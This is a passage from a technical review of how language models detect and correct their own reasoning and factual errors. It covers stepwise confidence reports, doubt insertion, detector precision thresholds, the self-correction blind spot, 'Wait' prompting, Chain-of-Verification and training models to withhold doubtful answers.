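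| Mistral-7B | 85% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 5 of 646 (0.8%) | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 88% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0 of 57 (0%) | 0.500 |

The last column gives the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates steps before any mistake from steps from the mistake onwards. It is the probability that a step from the second group has lower confidence than a step from the first, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Theron compared only steps at the same position, because mistakes accumulate as a solution goes on. Without that precaution, the step number alone reaches an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, far better than the models' own reports.

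Llama's confidence was a weak signal of mistakes. It fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of mistakes, compared with 4.1% of matching steps in sound solutions. A program that relied on such drops to detect mistakes would miss more than 90% of them.

Between 83% and 93% of attempts met the format requirements, which included both percentages after every step, so the models' failure can't be explained by refusal or inability to report confidence. But writing a percentage doesn't prove that the model evaluated the step. A model that is 95% sure of each of three steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, should be only about 86% sure of all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Instead, the on-track figure nearly always matched the figure for the latest step. At the first mistake, Qwen's on-track figure was on average 9 points higher than its step figures implied.

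A model's internal activity might also contain information about a mistake that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B after it had answered maths problems. The classifier separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence, which averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The classifier may have partly learned which problems were hard, but it also tended to give wrong attempts higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem.

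A self-evaluation score called P(true) fails too, as stated percentages do. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) tested it on questions that require several linked facts. The score identified the first wrong step with an AUROC of about 0.51, close to chance, for all three models. The problem therefore isn't confined to Theron's format or to maths.

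### Inserting doubt

In the second part of the experiment, Theron cut attempts off just after the first mistake, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Neither number showed what was wrong, and the two tags looked alike, so comparing the results isolates the effect of the doubt. Theron did the same after correct steps to measure the harm from a false alarm.

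Each model continued under the ordinary prompt and under one with an extra rule to re-examine its earlier steps if its on-track figure fell below 50%. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer. The last column, explained below, gives the minimum precision an error detector needs for inserting doubt to help.

| Model and prompt | After a mistake: own figures | After a mistake: 95% | After a mistake: 10% | After a correct step: 95% | After a correct step: 10% | Precision needed |
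|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 21.4 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 35.8% |
| Qwen, with rule | 26.2 | 23.0 | 38.0 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 27.7% |
| Llama, ordinary | 13.4 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 | 56.0% |
| Llama, with rule | 15.5 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 76.2 | 53.4 | 58.9% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 67.3% |
| Mistral, with rule | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 69.3 | 58.3 | 81.4% |
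| Phi-4, ordinary | 3.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4, with rule | 2.0 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 90.3 | 81.2 | 20.5% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the low confidence figure raised the correction rate by 3.7 points for Mistral and 22.5 points for Phi-4, compared with the high one. With the extra rule, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 35 points, and Phi-4 had the highest correction rate, 38.5%. An explicit remark beginning with "Wait" raised this to 43%. Phi-4's results come from only 25 unfinished solutions, because it made few mistakes on problems of suitable difficulty, and the 95% interval around 38.5% runs from 20% to 57%.

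After a correct step, the same doubt cut success by up to 22.8 points (for Llama with the rule). Theron searched the continuations for words such as "wait" and "mistake" to measure how often each model reconsidered its work. With the rule and the low figure, Llama did so in 92% of continuations, whether the last step was right or wrong. For the other models, the rates after correct and incorrect steps also differed by less than 6 points. The models were responding to the number, and whether the step was correct made little difference.

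The rule had little effect when the models supplied their own confidence percentages, because these rarely fell low enough to trigger it. Adding the rule changed the correction rate by between −1 and +5 points. An instruction such as "go back if your confidence drops below 50%" would therefore almost never take effect with these models.

Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors rather than repairing them. The evidence for poor detection is strong, but repair was weak too. Even when a model doubted the right step, more than 60% of continuations failed, on problems that the model could sometimes solve. Theron's counts imply that about 61% of Qwen's original attempts at the selected problems were right, along with 55% of Llama's, 42% of Mistral's and 60% of Phi-4's. Those averages somewhat overstate how often a fresh attempt would succeed, because mistakes come disproportionately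 from the harder problems. Still, the gap suggests that the faulty work held the models back even after they had started to doubt it, and that starting again might have been better.

### How precise a detector must be

If a model can't notice its own mistakes, a separate detector could insert the doubt. Its precision, π, is the share of its alarms that fall on real mistakes. Let G be the gain from inserting doubt at a mistake and L the loss from inserting it at a correct step. The average effect of an alarm is:

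πG − (1 − π)L

This is positive only if π exceeds L/(G + L). For Llama with the rule, G is 32.5 − 16.6 = 15.9 points and L is 76.2 − 53.4 = 22.8 points. The detector must therefore be right in at least 22.8/38.7, or 59%, of its alarms. Mistral needs the most precise detector because it repairs so little when the alarm is justified. Phi-4's threshold of 20.5% is the least certain because its loss after correct steps could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

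These thresholds come from comparing the low confidence figure with the high one, but in practice a developer would compare inserting the low figure with leaving the model's own figures alone. Theron tested the models' own figures only after mistakes, so the thresholds can't be fully recalculated. Using the models' own figures for the cases after mistakes raises the threshold under the ordinary prompt from 56% to 64% for Llama and from 67% to 81% for Mistral. The other thresholds change by about 5 points or less.

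Precision also depends on how often the model goes wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90% of first mistakes and 5% of correct steps. (These rates are an illustration.) If one step in 10 contains a first mistake, its precision is:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

That is enough for every model except Mistral. If only one step in 20 contains a first mistake, the same detector's precision falls to 49%, which is too low for Llama as well. So a more accurate model needs a better detector, just as it needs a more careful review. Drops in Llama's own confidence would make a very poor detector, because if one step in 10 contained a first mistake, only about 19% of the drops would mark a real one.

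Good external detectors exist for easy problems. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes one with 89.5% precision on school maths solutions from ProcessBench. That precision would clear all of Theron's thresholds if it held up in use. But when Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a leading detector on recent, very difficult maths questions in *Hard2Verify*, its score for finding errors dropped to 37.3, from 78.3 on ProcessBench.

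### Repair when the location is known

The idea that detecting an error and repairing it are separate abilities predates Theron's study. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first mistake in most of the solutions, and a program marked the rest. Five models then tried to find the mistakes. GPT-4 did best, correctly locating the mistake or reporting that there was none 53% of the time. The mistakes weren't obscure, since the annotators agreed with one another almost perfectly.

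For the repair test, a program cut PaLM 2's solution just before the marked mistake and had the model rewrite that step, up to eight times, until it produced something different. The model then finished the solution. This corrected between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while going back to a random step corrected only 5% to 22%.

However, nobody told PaLM 2 about its mistake. The program deleted the faulty step, so the model never had to reread it or decide whether to abandon it. The faulty step remained in the text that Theron's models were continuing, which may have made repair harder.

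Tyen and colleagues also simulated detectors of varying accuracy. On most of the puzzles, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers made wrong once the detector located mistakes correctly about 60–70% of the time. This is a different measure from Theron's precision, but both results show that an imperfect detector can be useful. The small detector they trained located mistakes correctly only 6% to 38% of the time. Even when every mistake was located correctly, the benefit depended on the model's starting score. On a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them, they calculated that a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

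Identifying a wrong answer without locating the error seems to help much less. Yuan and colleagues had two Qwen2.5 models revise only the answers that were wrong, so no right answer could be spoiled. Accuracy rose by 1 point, from 60% to 61% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 70% to 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Telling a model where its error is can do harm when the location comes from the model itself. Li had models identify their own faulty step and then correct the solution with that hint. GPT-3.5-Turbo's correction rate fell from 27% to 15%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 of its 30 errors with the hint and 5 without it, although Li writes in the summary that hints hurt all three models. The other two models' rates most likely fell because those models, which are weaker, often pointed to the wrong step.

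### Larger and newer models

The models Theron tested are small by current standards, and none is a reasoning model. The Qwen, Llama and Mistral models date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a frontier reasoning model, but several studies from 2026 cover parts of it.

The closest parallel for repair is a study of office work on a computer. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models had failed and restored the computer to various points after the decisive mistake. The model that had made the mistake then took over. It was given no hint, warned that an earlier mistake existed, or told the step, application and type of mistake. The table shows how often three frontier models then completed the task.

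| Model | Restored states | No hint | Warning only | Location and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

Without a hint, the three models pointed out that something was wrong in only 31% to 38% of cases. Telling them where the error was helped about three times as much as only warning them that there was one, which fits the older studies. Even with the location, 58% to 69% of attempts failed, so repair remained difficult for frontier models too. The sample excludes any mistake that a model undid in its original run, so it can't show how often these models catch their mistakes overall. GPT 5.5, for instance, completed 85% of the tasks when it started from the beginning.

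The best evidence on step-by-step confidence in large models is from August 2026. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues had five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, state their confidence at each step of long web searches and expert-level questions. Confidence predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the last step. The models' average confidence halfway through was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

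These figures concern the final result, not whether a particular step was wrong. A model that doubts one line of search can drop it and succeed with another, so low confidence midway may be reasonable. On coding tasks, where early actions are harder to undo, three of the models had midway AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues also compared two uses of confidence on the search and expert questions. Restarting when the model had low confidence in its finished answer gave higher accuracy than interrupting it whenever its confidence fell, for a similar number of steps. This fits the suspicion that Theron's models would have done better by starting over.

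Models show similar weaknesses in physical tasks. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) carry out household tasks in a simulator and report their progress, with a confidence figure, as they went. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier work. The models often missed setbacks and reported progress when nothing had changed. They were generally overconfident, but their confidence still helped somewhat to tell right judgments from wrong ones.

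Reasoning models may also act on a problem without reporting it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares how reasoning models and ordinary models from the same three families respond when a software tool malfunctions. The reasoning models noticed the fault less often, by 4 to 17 points, but changed their next action more often, by 10 points on average. Only the Qwen family showed both differences reliably. If the pattern holds more generally, a test like Theron's could underestimate a reasoning model, because the model might correct a mistake while its stated confidence stayed at 99%.

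Reports on finished work can be far more accurate. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, stated whether they had solved tasks in formal mathematics. Their reports matched the grader's verdict in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten mismatches were false claims of success. But a program can check formal proofs, so these models probably didn't have to rely on their own judgment.

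## Errors that models correct in other people's text but not in their own

Theron's models seldom noticed mistakes in the solutions they were writing. They may not have known enough to recognize the mistakes, or they may have recognized them only in someone else's work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished between these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply.

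The simplest items need no reasoning. In one, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. When the user's message contained both, the model in Tsui's example replied that 3 was not correct and that the answer was 2. When the user asked only the question and a program began the model's reply with "The answer is 3.", the model ended the reply there without correcting the error. Its correction of the user's message shows that it could produce the right answer.

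Tsui measures the gap between the two conditions with a figure called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. For the item above, it is 0 in the first condition and 1 in the second, so the blind spot is 1 − 0/1, or 100%. Over all 286 simple items, Claude Sonnet 4 (a frontier model from 2025) scored 42.7% when the error was in its own reply and 99.7% when it was in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

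### Results for open and closed models

Besides the simple items, Tsui used 1,313 school maths problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had written into the solution, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model had really made. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models that answered without long reasoning. (Four were Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode turned off.)

| Where the error was | Simple questions | School maths | Harder maths |
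|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but it varied widely between models. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B recovered from about 0.35%. Larger models didn't always do better. On the harder maths, Qwen2.5's blind spot was about 75% at both 7 and 72 billion parameters.

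The blind spot also occurs in closed models and on tasks other than maths. Tsui could test only two closed models, both from Anthropic, because most providers don't let a user write the start of the model's reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average blind spot was 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on the object-tracking and logical deduction puzzles that Tyen and colleagues had collected.

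The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because a user's message calls for a reply, while "The answer is 3." in the model's own turn already looks like a complete reply. A model that ignored the user's suggestion and worked out 1 + 1 would count as having corrected the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of whose turn it is.

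### Naming an error and getting the answer right

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed part of this difficulty by ending every condition with the same request to audit the reasoning. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's earlier reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated it word for word in a user's message, in a software tool's output, or in a block of text labeled as memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

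Adding a copy of the false claim from an outside source raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o identified the false claim in 40% of maths problems with the audit request alone and in 90% when a user's message repeated the claim. Repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning barely helped, so repetition alone can't explain most of the gain.

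Final accuracy didn't rise along with explicit corrections. Llama-3.3-70B never identified the false claim after the audit request alone, yet it got 70% of the final answers right, because it often recalculated without commenting on the mistake. With a copy in the memory block, it identified the claim in 87% of cases but got only 57% of the answers right. That fall could be chance, since each combination had only 30 problems and none of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. Counting explicit corrections may therefore overstate the benefit of a change that only makes a model point out the error.

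The same experiment compared different wordings of a self-monitoring prompt. Qwen2.5-72B identified the false claim in 5 of 30 problems when asked to audit its reasoning, in 1 when warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and in none when warned about the arithmetic. It identified the claim in 7 when asked to restate its intermediate results and verify them. These numbers are small, and the problems were chosen because the model had already missed the error in them, but the results give no reason to think that a general warning helps.

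### Why planted errors are easier

A planted error is usually one that the model would not have made. GPT-4.1 inserted errors into solutions to problems that many of the tested models could solve, so those models had the knowledge to correct them. Tsui chose planted errors to distinguish a failure to use knowledge from a lack of it. A natural error often comes from a misreading or a gap in knowledge, which the model still has when it looks again.

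Tsui checked this with mistakes that three small models had made on maths and factual questions and had not corrected. When these mistakes were presented as a user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, recovered from 89.5% of the planted school maths errors in the user's message but from only 6.4% of its own maths errors presented the same way. Many of the problems it had got wrong itself were harder, which accounts for some of the difference, but its recovery rate was still only 12.5% when the two hardest groups of competition problems were excluded.

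These percentages can't be read as blind-spot rates, because Tsui selected only errors that the models had left uncorrected. Accuracy in the original condition was therefore zero, and the formula would give 100% however few errors the models could fix. Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower limit on how many errors the models knew enough to catch, though some of those corrections may be lucky second attempts. The models still left most of the natural errors uncorrected when the text was attributed to someone else, so the 64.5% average is a poor guide to how many mistakes a developer could eliminate by presenting a model's work as someone else's.

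Planted errors may also bias results the other way, making models look more critical of their own work than they are. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studied ten frontier models and found that they judged an output most leniently when they had just produced it themselves.

### What adding "Wait" shows

Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, to roughly 7%, with no training and no hint about what was wrong. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy over the three tests rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost equal to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well.

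This is good evidence that the models could correct the planted errors but were not doing so. A model that has given a complete answer will most likely end its reply, but if "Wait" is added after the answer, it will most likely recheck the answer. Tsui suggests that models learn this association during pretraining.

Tests on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, suggest a second way to get models to correct their own errors. Tsui measured how the models' internal activity at the end of an error differed between errors in a user's message and errors in the model's own reply. Shifting the activity toward the pattern for a user's message raised Llama's accuracy on school maths errors in its own reply from 1.9% to 25.8%, and Qwen's from 19.0% to 31.4%. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it probably doesn't work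 by making the models treat their own text as a user's.

### The cost on right answers

Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A word that made a model abandon every answer, right or wrong, could score as well as one that made it look for mistakes. Tsui reports no test on correct answers. In Theron's similar experiment, a low confidence figure after a correct step cut success by as much as 22.8 points, which gives some reason for concern.

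Later studies offer partial evidence about the effect of "Wait" itself. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a rule that added the word to any response that ended early or lacked a final answer, whether or not the response was correct. The rule restored some of the accuracy that a model had lost through further training. Undamaged models lost 1.1 to 2.5 points of accuracy, except in one case where the loss was 9.3. These are net changes, so the share of right answers that the models changed to wrong ones could be larger.

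Reasoning models that are repeatedly made to continue can also abandon a right answer. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), repeated use of "Wait" to make a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family continue lengthened its reasoning from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, while accuracy fell steadily. In one example, the model found the right answer and confirmed it after two forced restarts, then reconsidered a part it had already settled and finished with a wrong answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right once reasoning passed about 7,000 tokens, and this happened sooner on easier problems.

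That is much harsher than adding one "Wait" after a short reply, so fewer right answers could turn wrong in Tsui's setting. To measure this, researchers would need to add the word to right and wrong answers that ordinary models had produced themselves, and count separately how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers became wrong.

*SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a fault in a simulation would overturn the recommendation based on it. In a full review of its own choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and made 10 new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra made almost as many new errors (15) as it corrected (17).

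### Examples of correction in training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data. People who write and rate example answers prefer polished ones, so a model rarely sees an answer that goes wrong and then recovers. To test this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none of these words, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write much longer text, which must explain part of this gap, and "However" doesn't always introduce a correction.

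A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two epochs on 5,306 short reasoning examples from one of the two collections, and the average blind spot fell by 76%.

| Test | Error in the model's reply, before → after | Error in the user's message, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 83% → 9% |
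| School maths | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder maths | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 89% → 21% |

The fall in the blind spot somewhat exaggerates the improvement. On the first two tests, the trained model became worse at correcting users' errors, which shrinks the blind spot even if the model corrects itself no better. Had its accuracy on users' errors stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 22% on the simple questions and 44% on school maths. The gains in the first column are still large. Over 98% of the training examples were not about maths, so the model probably learned a habit of rechecking its work rather than new mathematical knowledge. Yaron and colleagues similarly argue that Humains-Junior learned to check from customer service conversations.

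The habit of rechecking an answer may not include much skill at correcting it. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning about the same 6,000 maths problems, but varied the share of examples in which the writer changed a wrong answer to a right one. In the rest, the writer only confirmed an answer that was already right. Training on more corrections did not make the models noticeably better at correcting their own errors. When Llama-3.1-8B had given a wrong answer, its next answer was right 5.0% of the time if none of its training examples contained a correction and 5.3% if all of them did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%.

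The two results are compatible if even confirming examples teach a model to recheck its work. Rechecking would be enough to fix most planted errors, which the model can already correct, but not the natural errors that Kang and colleagues measured. Their results are evidence against the narrower claim that models fail to correct themselves because their training included too few examples of wrong answers being corrected.

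### Earlier and later training methods

Researchers had tried to train self-correction directly before reasoning models became common. In *Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024), Han, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on examples that contained an answer, a check of that answer and, where necessary, a new answer. They excluded the wrong answers from what the models learned to imitate, so that the models wouldn't learn to make the mistakes.

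SCoRe, a method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own attempts. The model answers twice and receives an additional reward when the second answer corrects the first. Because the errors in training are the model's own, this avoids the mismatch between planted and natural mistakes.

Developers of reasoning models have since relied on broader training that rewards correct final answers, often after fine-tuning on long reasoning that already contains checks. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced where these models get the word "wait". Of 18 models that went straight to reinforcement learning from a starting model that almost never wrote the word, only one began to use it regularly, although accuracy on a maths test rose by a median of 42.9 points. Of 14 models fine-tuned on written reasoning from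 a similar start, 13 began to use it regularly. This supports Tsui's account of where the habit comes from. It also shows that a model can become much better at maths without writing "wait", though it may still reconsider steps in other words or without writing anything.

A more recent method, *SkillFactory* (2025), trains models on attempts and reflections marked with tags, so that they learn to restart and check. Even so, pushing these models to think for longer didn't reliably help. It raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 17.5% to 22.8% but lowered it on school maths from 67.7% to 66.1%. Some of the gains came from breaking the model out of a repetitive loop.

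### Whether written reflections change the answer

Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. After a planted error in the harder maths problems, QwQ-32B's first word was "Wait" 77% of the time. Reasoning models also check their work many times when nobody has planted an error, and those checks very rarely change the answer.

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five maths tests. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer, and counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on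 easy problems than on hard ones, although they made more errors on the hard ones.

A low rate of change isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the first answers were right and a check should leave those unchanged. The method also misses any mistake that a model fixes before its first answer. This matters because the role of "wait" seems to change as the model works. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), the word often introduces a change of course before the model becomes confident in an answer, and usually introduces a double-check afterwards.

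The word does carry some information about errors. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic mistakes in partial solutions and let a version of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, continue. After reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" within two sentences of 73.7% of the mistakes and 25.4% of the error-free steps. Before that training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. This is far better than the confidence figures from Theron's models, though planted arithmetic slips are probably easier to notice than a model's own. It would still produce many false alarms. If one step in 10 contained a mistake, the share of these "waits" that followed a real one would be:

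(0.1 × 0.737) ÷ (0.1 × 0.737 + 0.9 × 0.254) ≈ 24%

A false alarm may do no harm if the model then confirms the step, as it does in most reflections. Kang and colleagues estimated how much the later checks help by stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found its first answer. The model wrote 30% less, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of that loss may come from the detector stopping the model too soon, but the checks probably still added a few points of accuracy on these tests.

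## Checking facts recalled from memory: where missing knowledge limits the gain

A model can check a sum by redoing it, or a claim by comparing it with a document it has been given. But when it answers from memory, it can check the answer only against the same memory that supplied it. For example, a model might recall that Dwight Eisenhower was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared in 1950, when the president was in fact Harry Truman.

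How much a check can achieve depends on what the model learned in training. If it learned that Truman was president in 1950, rewording the question may bring out the right name. If it never learned this, the best it can do is withhold the answer. Experiments on recalled facts therefore need to count corrected errors separately from withheld answers.

### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer from memory, write questions to test the facts in the draft, answer those questions, and revise the draft. In one example, the model was asked to name politicians born in New York, and its draft list began with Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

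A model that can see its draft while answering the questions tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The team tested this by comparing two versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the separate version, it answered each question in a new prompt without the draft. They used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. It had no instruction tuning, so their prompts included worked examples of the steps.

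| Task | Draft only | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace, share of names right | 17% | 29% | 32% |
| Wikipedia categories, share of items right | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Short factual questions, F1 | 39% | 46% | 48% |
| Biographies, share of facts supported | 55.9% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it gives. Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks. The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the exact size of the differences on them is uncertain. The biography score rose further, to 71.4%, when the model also compared each new answer with the draft and marked any inconsistency before revising.

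Much of the improvement came from deleting claims. On the birthplace lists, the best version (which answered all the checking questions together, without the draft) cut wrong names from 2.95 per question to 0.68, but it also cut right names from 0.59 to 0.38. Over the whole test, wrong names fell from about 165 to 38 and right names from 33 to 21. More than a third of the right names were lost, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call a relatively small reduction.

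The biographies lost much less. In the version with the explicit comparison, their average length fell from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these lengths by the scores gives roughly 9.3 supported facts before and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5. On the short factual questions, the model gave 46% of the right answers, up from 38%, so the procedure can recover facts that the draft left out.

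Some of these facts must already have been in the model's memory, because it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly, although only about 17% of the names in its draft lists were right. The two figures measure different tasks, and the method works because giving one person's birthplace, as the check requires, is easier than thinking of people who share a birthplace.

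Open questions also worked slightly better than yes/no questions, with 22% of items right on the Wikipedia categories compared with 19%. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

Chain-of-Verification helps less when the model knows little about a subject. PerplexityAI, which searches for information, did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts but worse on more common ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own knowledge limits how much the method can help. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about engineering, where a model without outside data may confirm its own wrong answer.

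### When a separate answer repeats the mistake

Hiding the draft doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. When asked to judge a wrong answer, the models accepted it 71% of the time on average, and each was more likely to accept its own errors than another model's. When the team then hid the wrong answers and had the models solve the problems again, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases.

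A narrower question worked better. The team had each model identify the smallest visible difference between its accepted answer and a rival one, then look for that difference in the image without seeing either answer. This check rejected 2,809 wrong answers and 1,064 right ones that the models had accepted. Reading an image differs from recalling a fact, but the result fits the birthplace example, where it was more useful to ask about one person than to request another list.

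In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), a model writes four questions about the facts in an explanation and answers them without seeing that explanation. The model can still see the original exam question, though, so it could reason its way back to the same wrong answer.

### Training models to withhold doubtful answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used a method called VeriFY to train eight models of 2 to 12 billion parameters to check a factual answer and withhold it if the check failed. The *Peanuts* error comes from one of their training examples.

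To build each example, the researchers had the small model answer a trivia question. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, then wrote a verification question about the same fact, such as which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared. The small model answered this question without seeing its first answer, then answered the original question again, this time seeing the verification question and its answer. The larger model judged whether the two answers to the original question agreed. The example ended with the answer if they did, and with a statement that the model did not know enough if they didn't.

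In the *Peanuts* example, the small model changed its answer from Eisenhower to Truman and then gave neither. The training therefore teaches a model to treat disagreement between its answers as a sign that it lacks the knowledge, even when the second answer is right.

The team kept only examples in which the check had reached the right verdict, agreeing with a correct first answer or disagreeing with a wrong one. They also tried not to teach the models the wrong answers in the examples. In one version, the model read everything up to the last wrong answer but learned to reproduce only what followed it. The table gives that version's results on new questions from the same trivia collection.

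| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Withheld after training | Share of withheld questions that the model had answered correctly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5% → 55.5% | 40.8% → 19.6% | 24.9% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5% → 52.2% | 40.5% → 19.1% | 28.7% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5% → 62.4% | 21.4% → 12.7% | 24.9% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1% → 51.7% | 42.8% → 10.4% | 37.9% | 24% |
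| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 61.1% | 32.2% → 10.5% | 28.3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% | 14.5% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% | 15.3% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8% → 70.9% | 23.1% → 7.2% | 21.9% | 35% |

Wrong answers fell by a third to three quarters, and right answers fell by 1 to 6 points. The models repaired few errors. Even counting the right answers that each model now withheld, its total of right answers rose by only 1 to 5 points. One would expect this if most errors came from facts that the models did not know.

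The more facts a model can recall, the more correct answers it loses by withholding. Of the questions they declined, the four larger models had previously answered 26% to 37% correctly, compared with 20% to 25% for the four smaller models.

### Fewer errors or more answers

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Give each right answer 1 point, each withheld answer 0, and each wrong answer a penalty of c points. Training then raises the total score only if:

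c > fall in right answers ÷ fall in wrong answers

For Gemma-2-2B, the threshold is 3.0 ÷ 21.2, or 0.14, so the training is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does little harm. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 4.1 ÷ 5.1, or 0.80. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to c = 0, and the training lowered it for all eight models.

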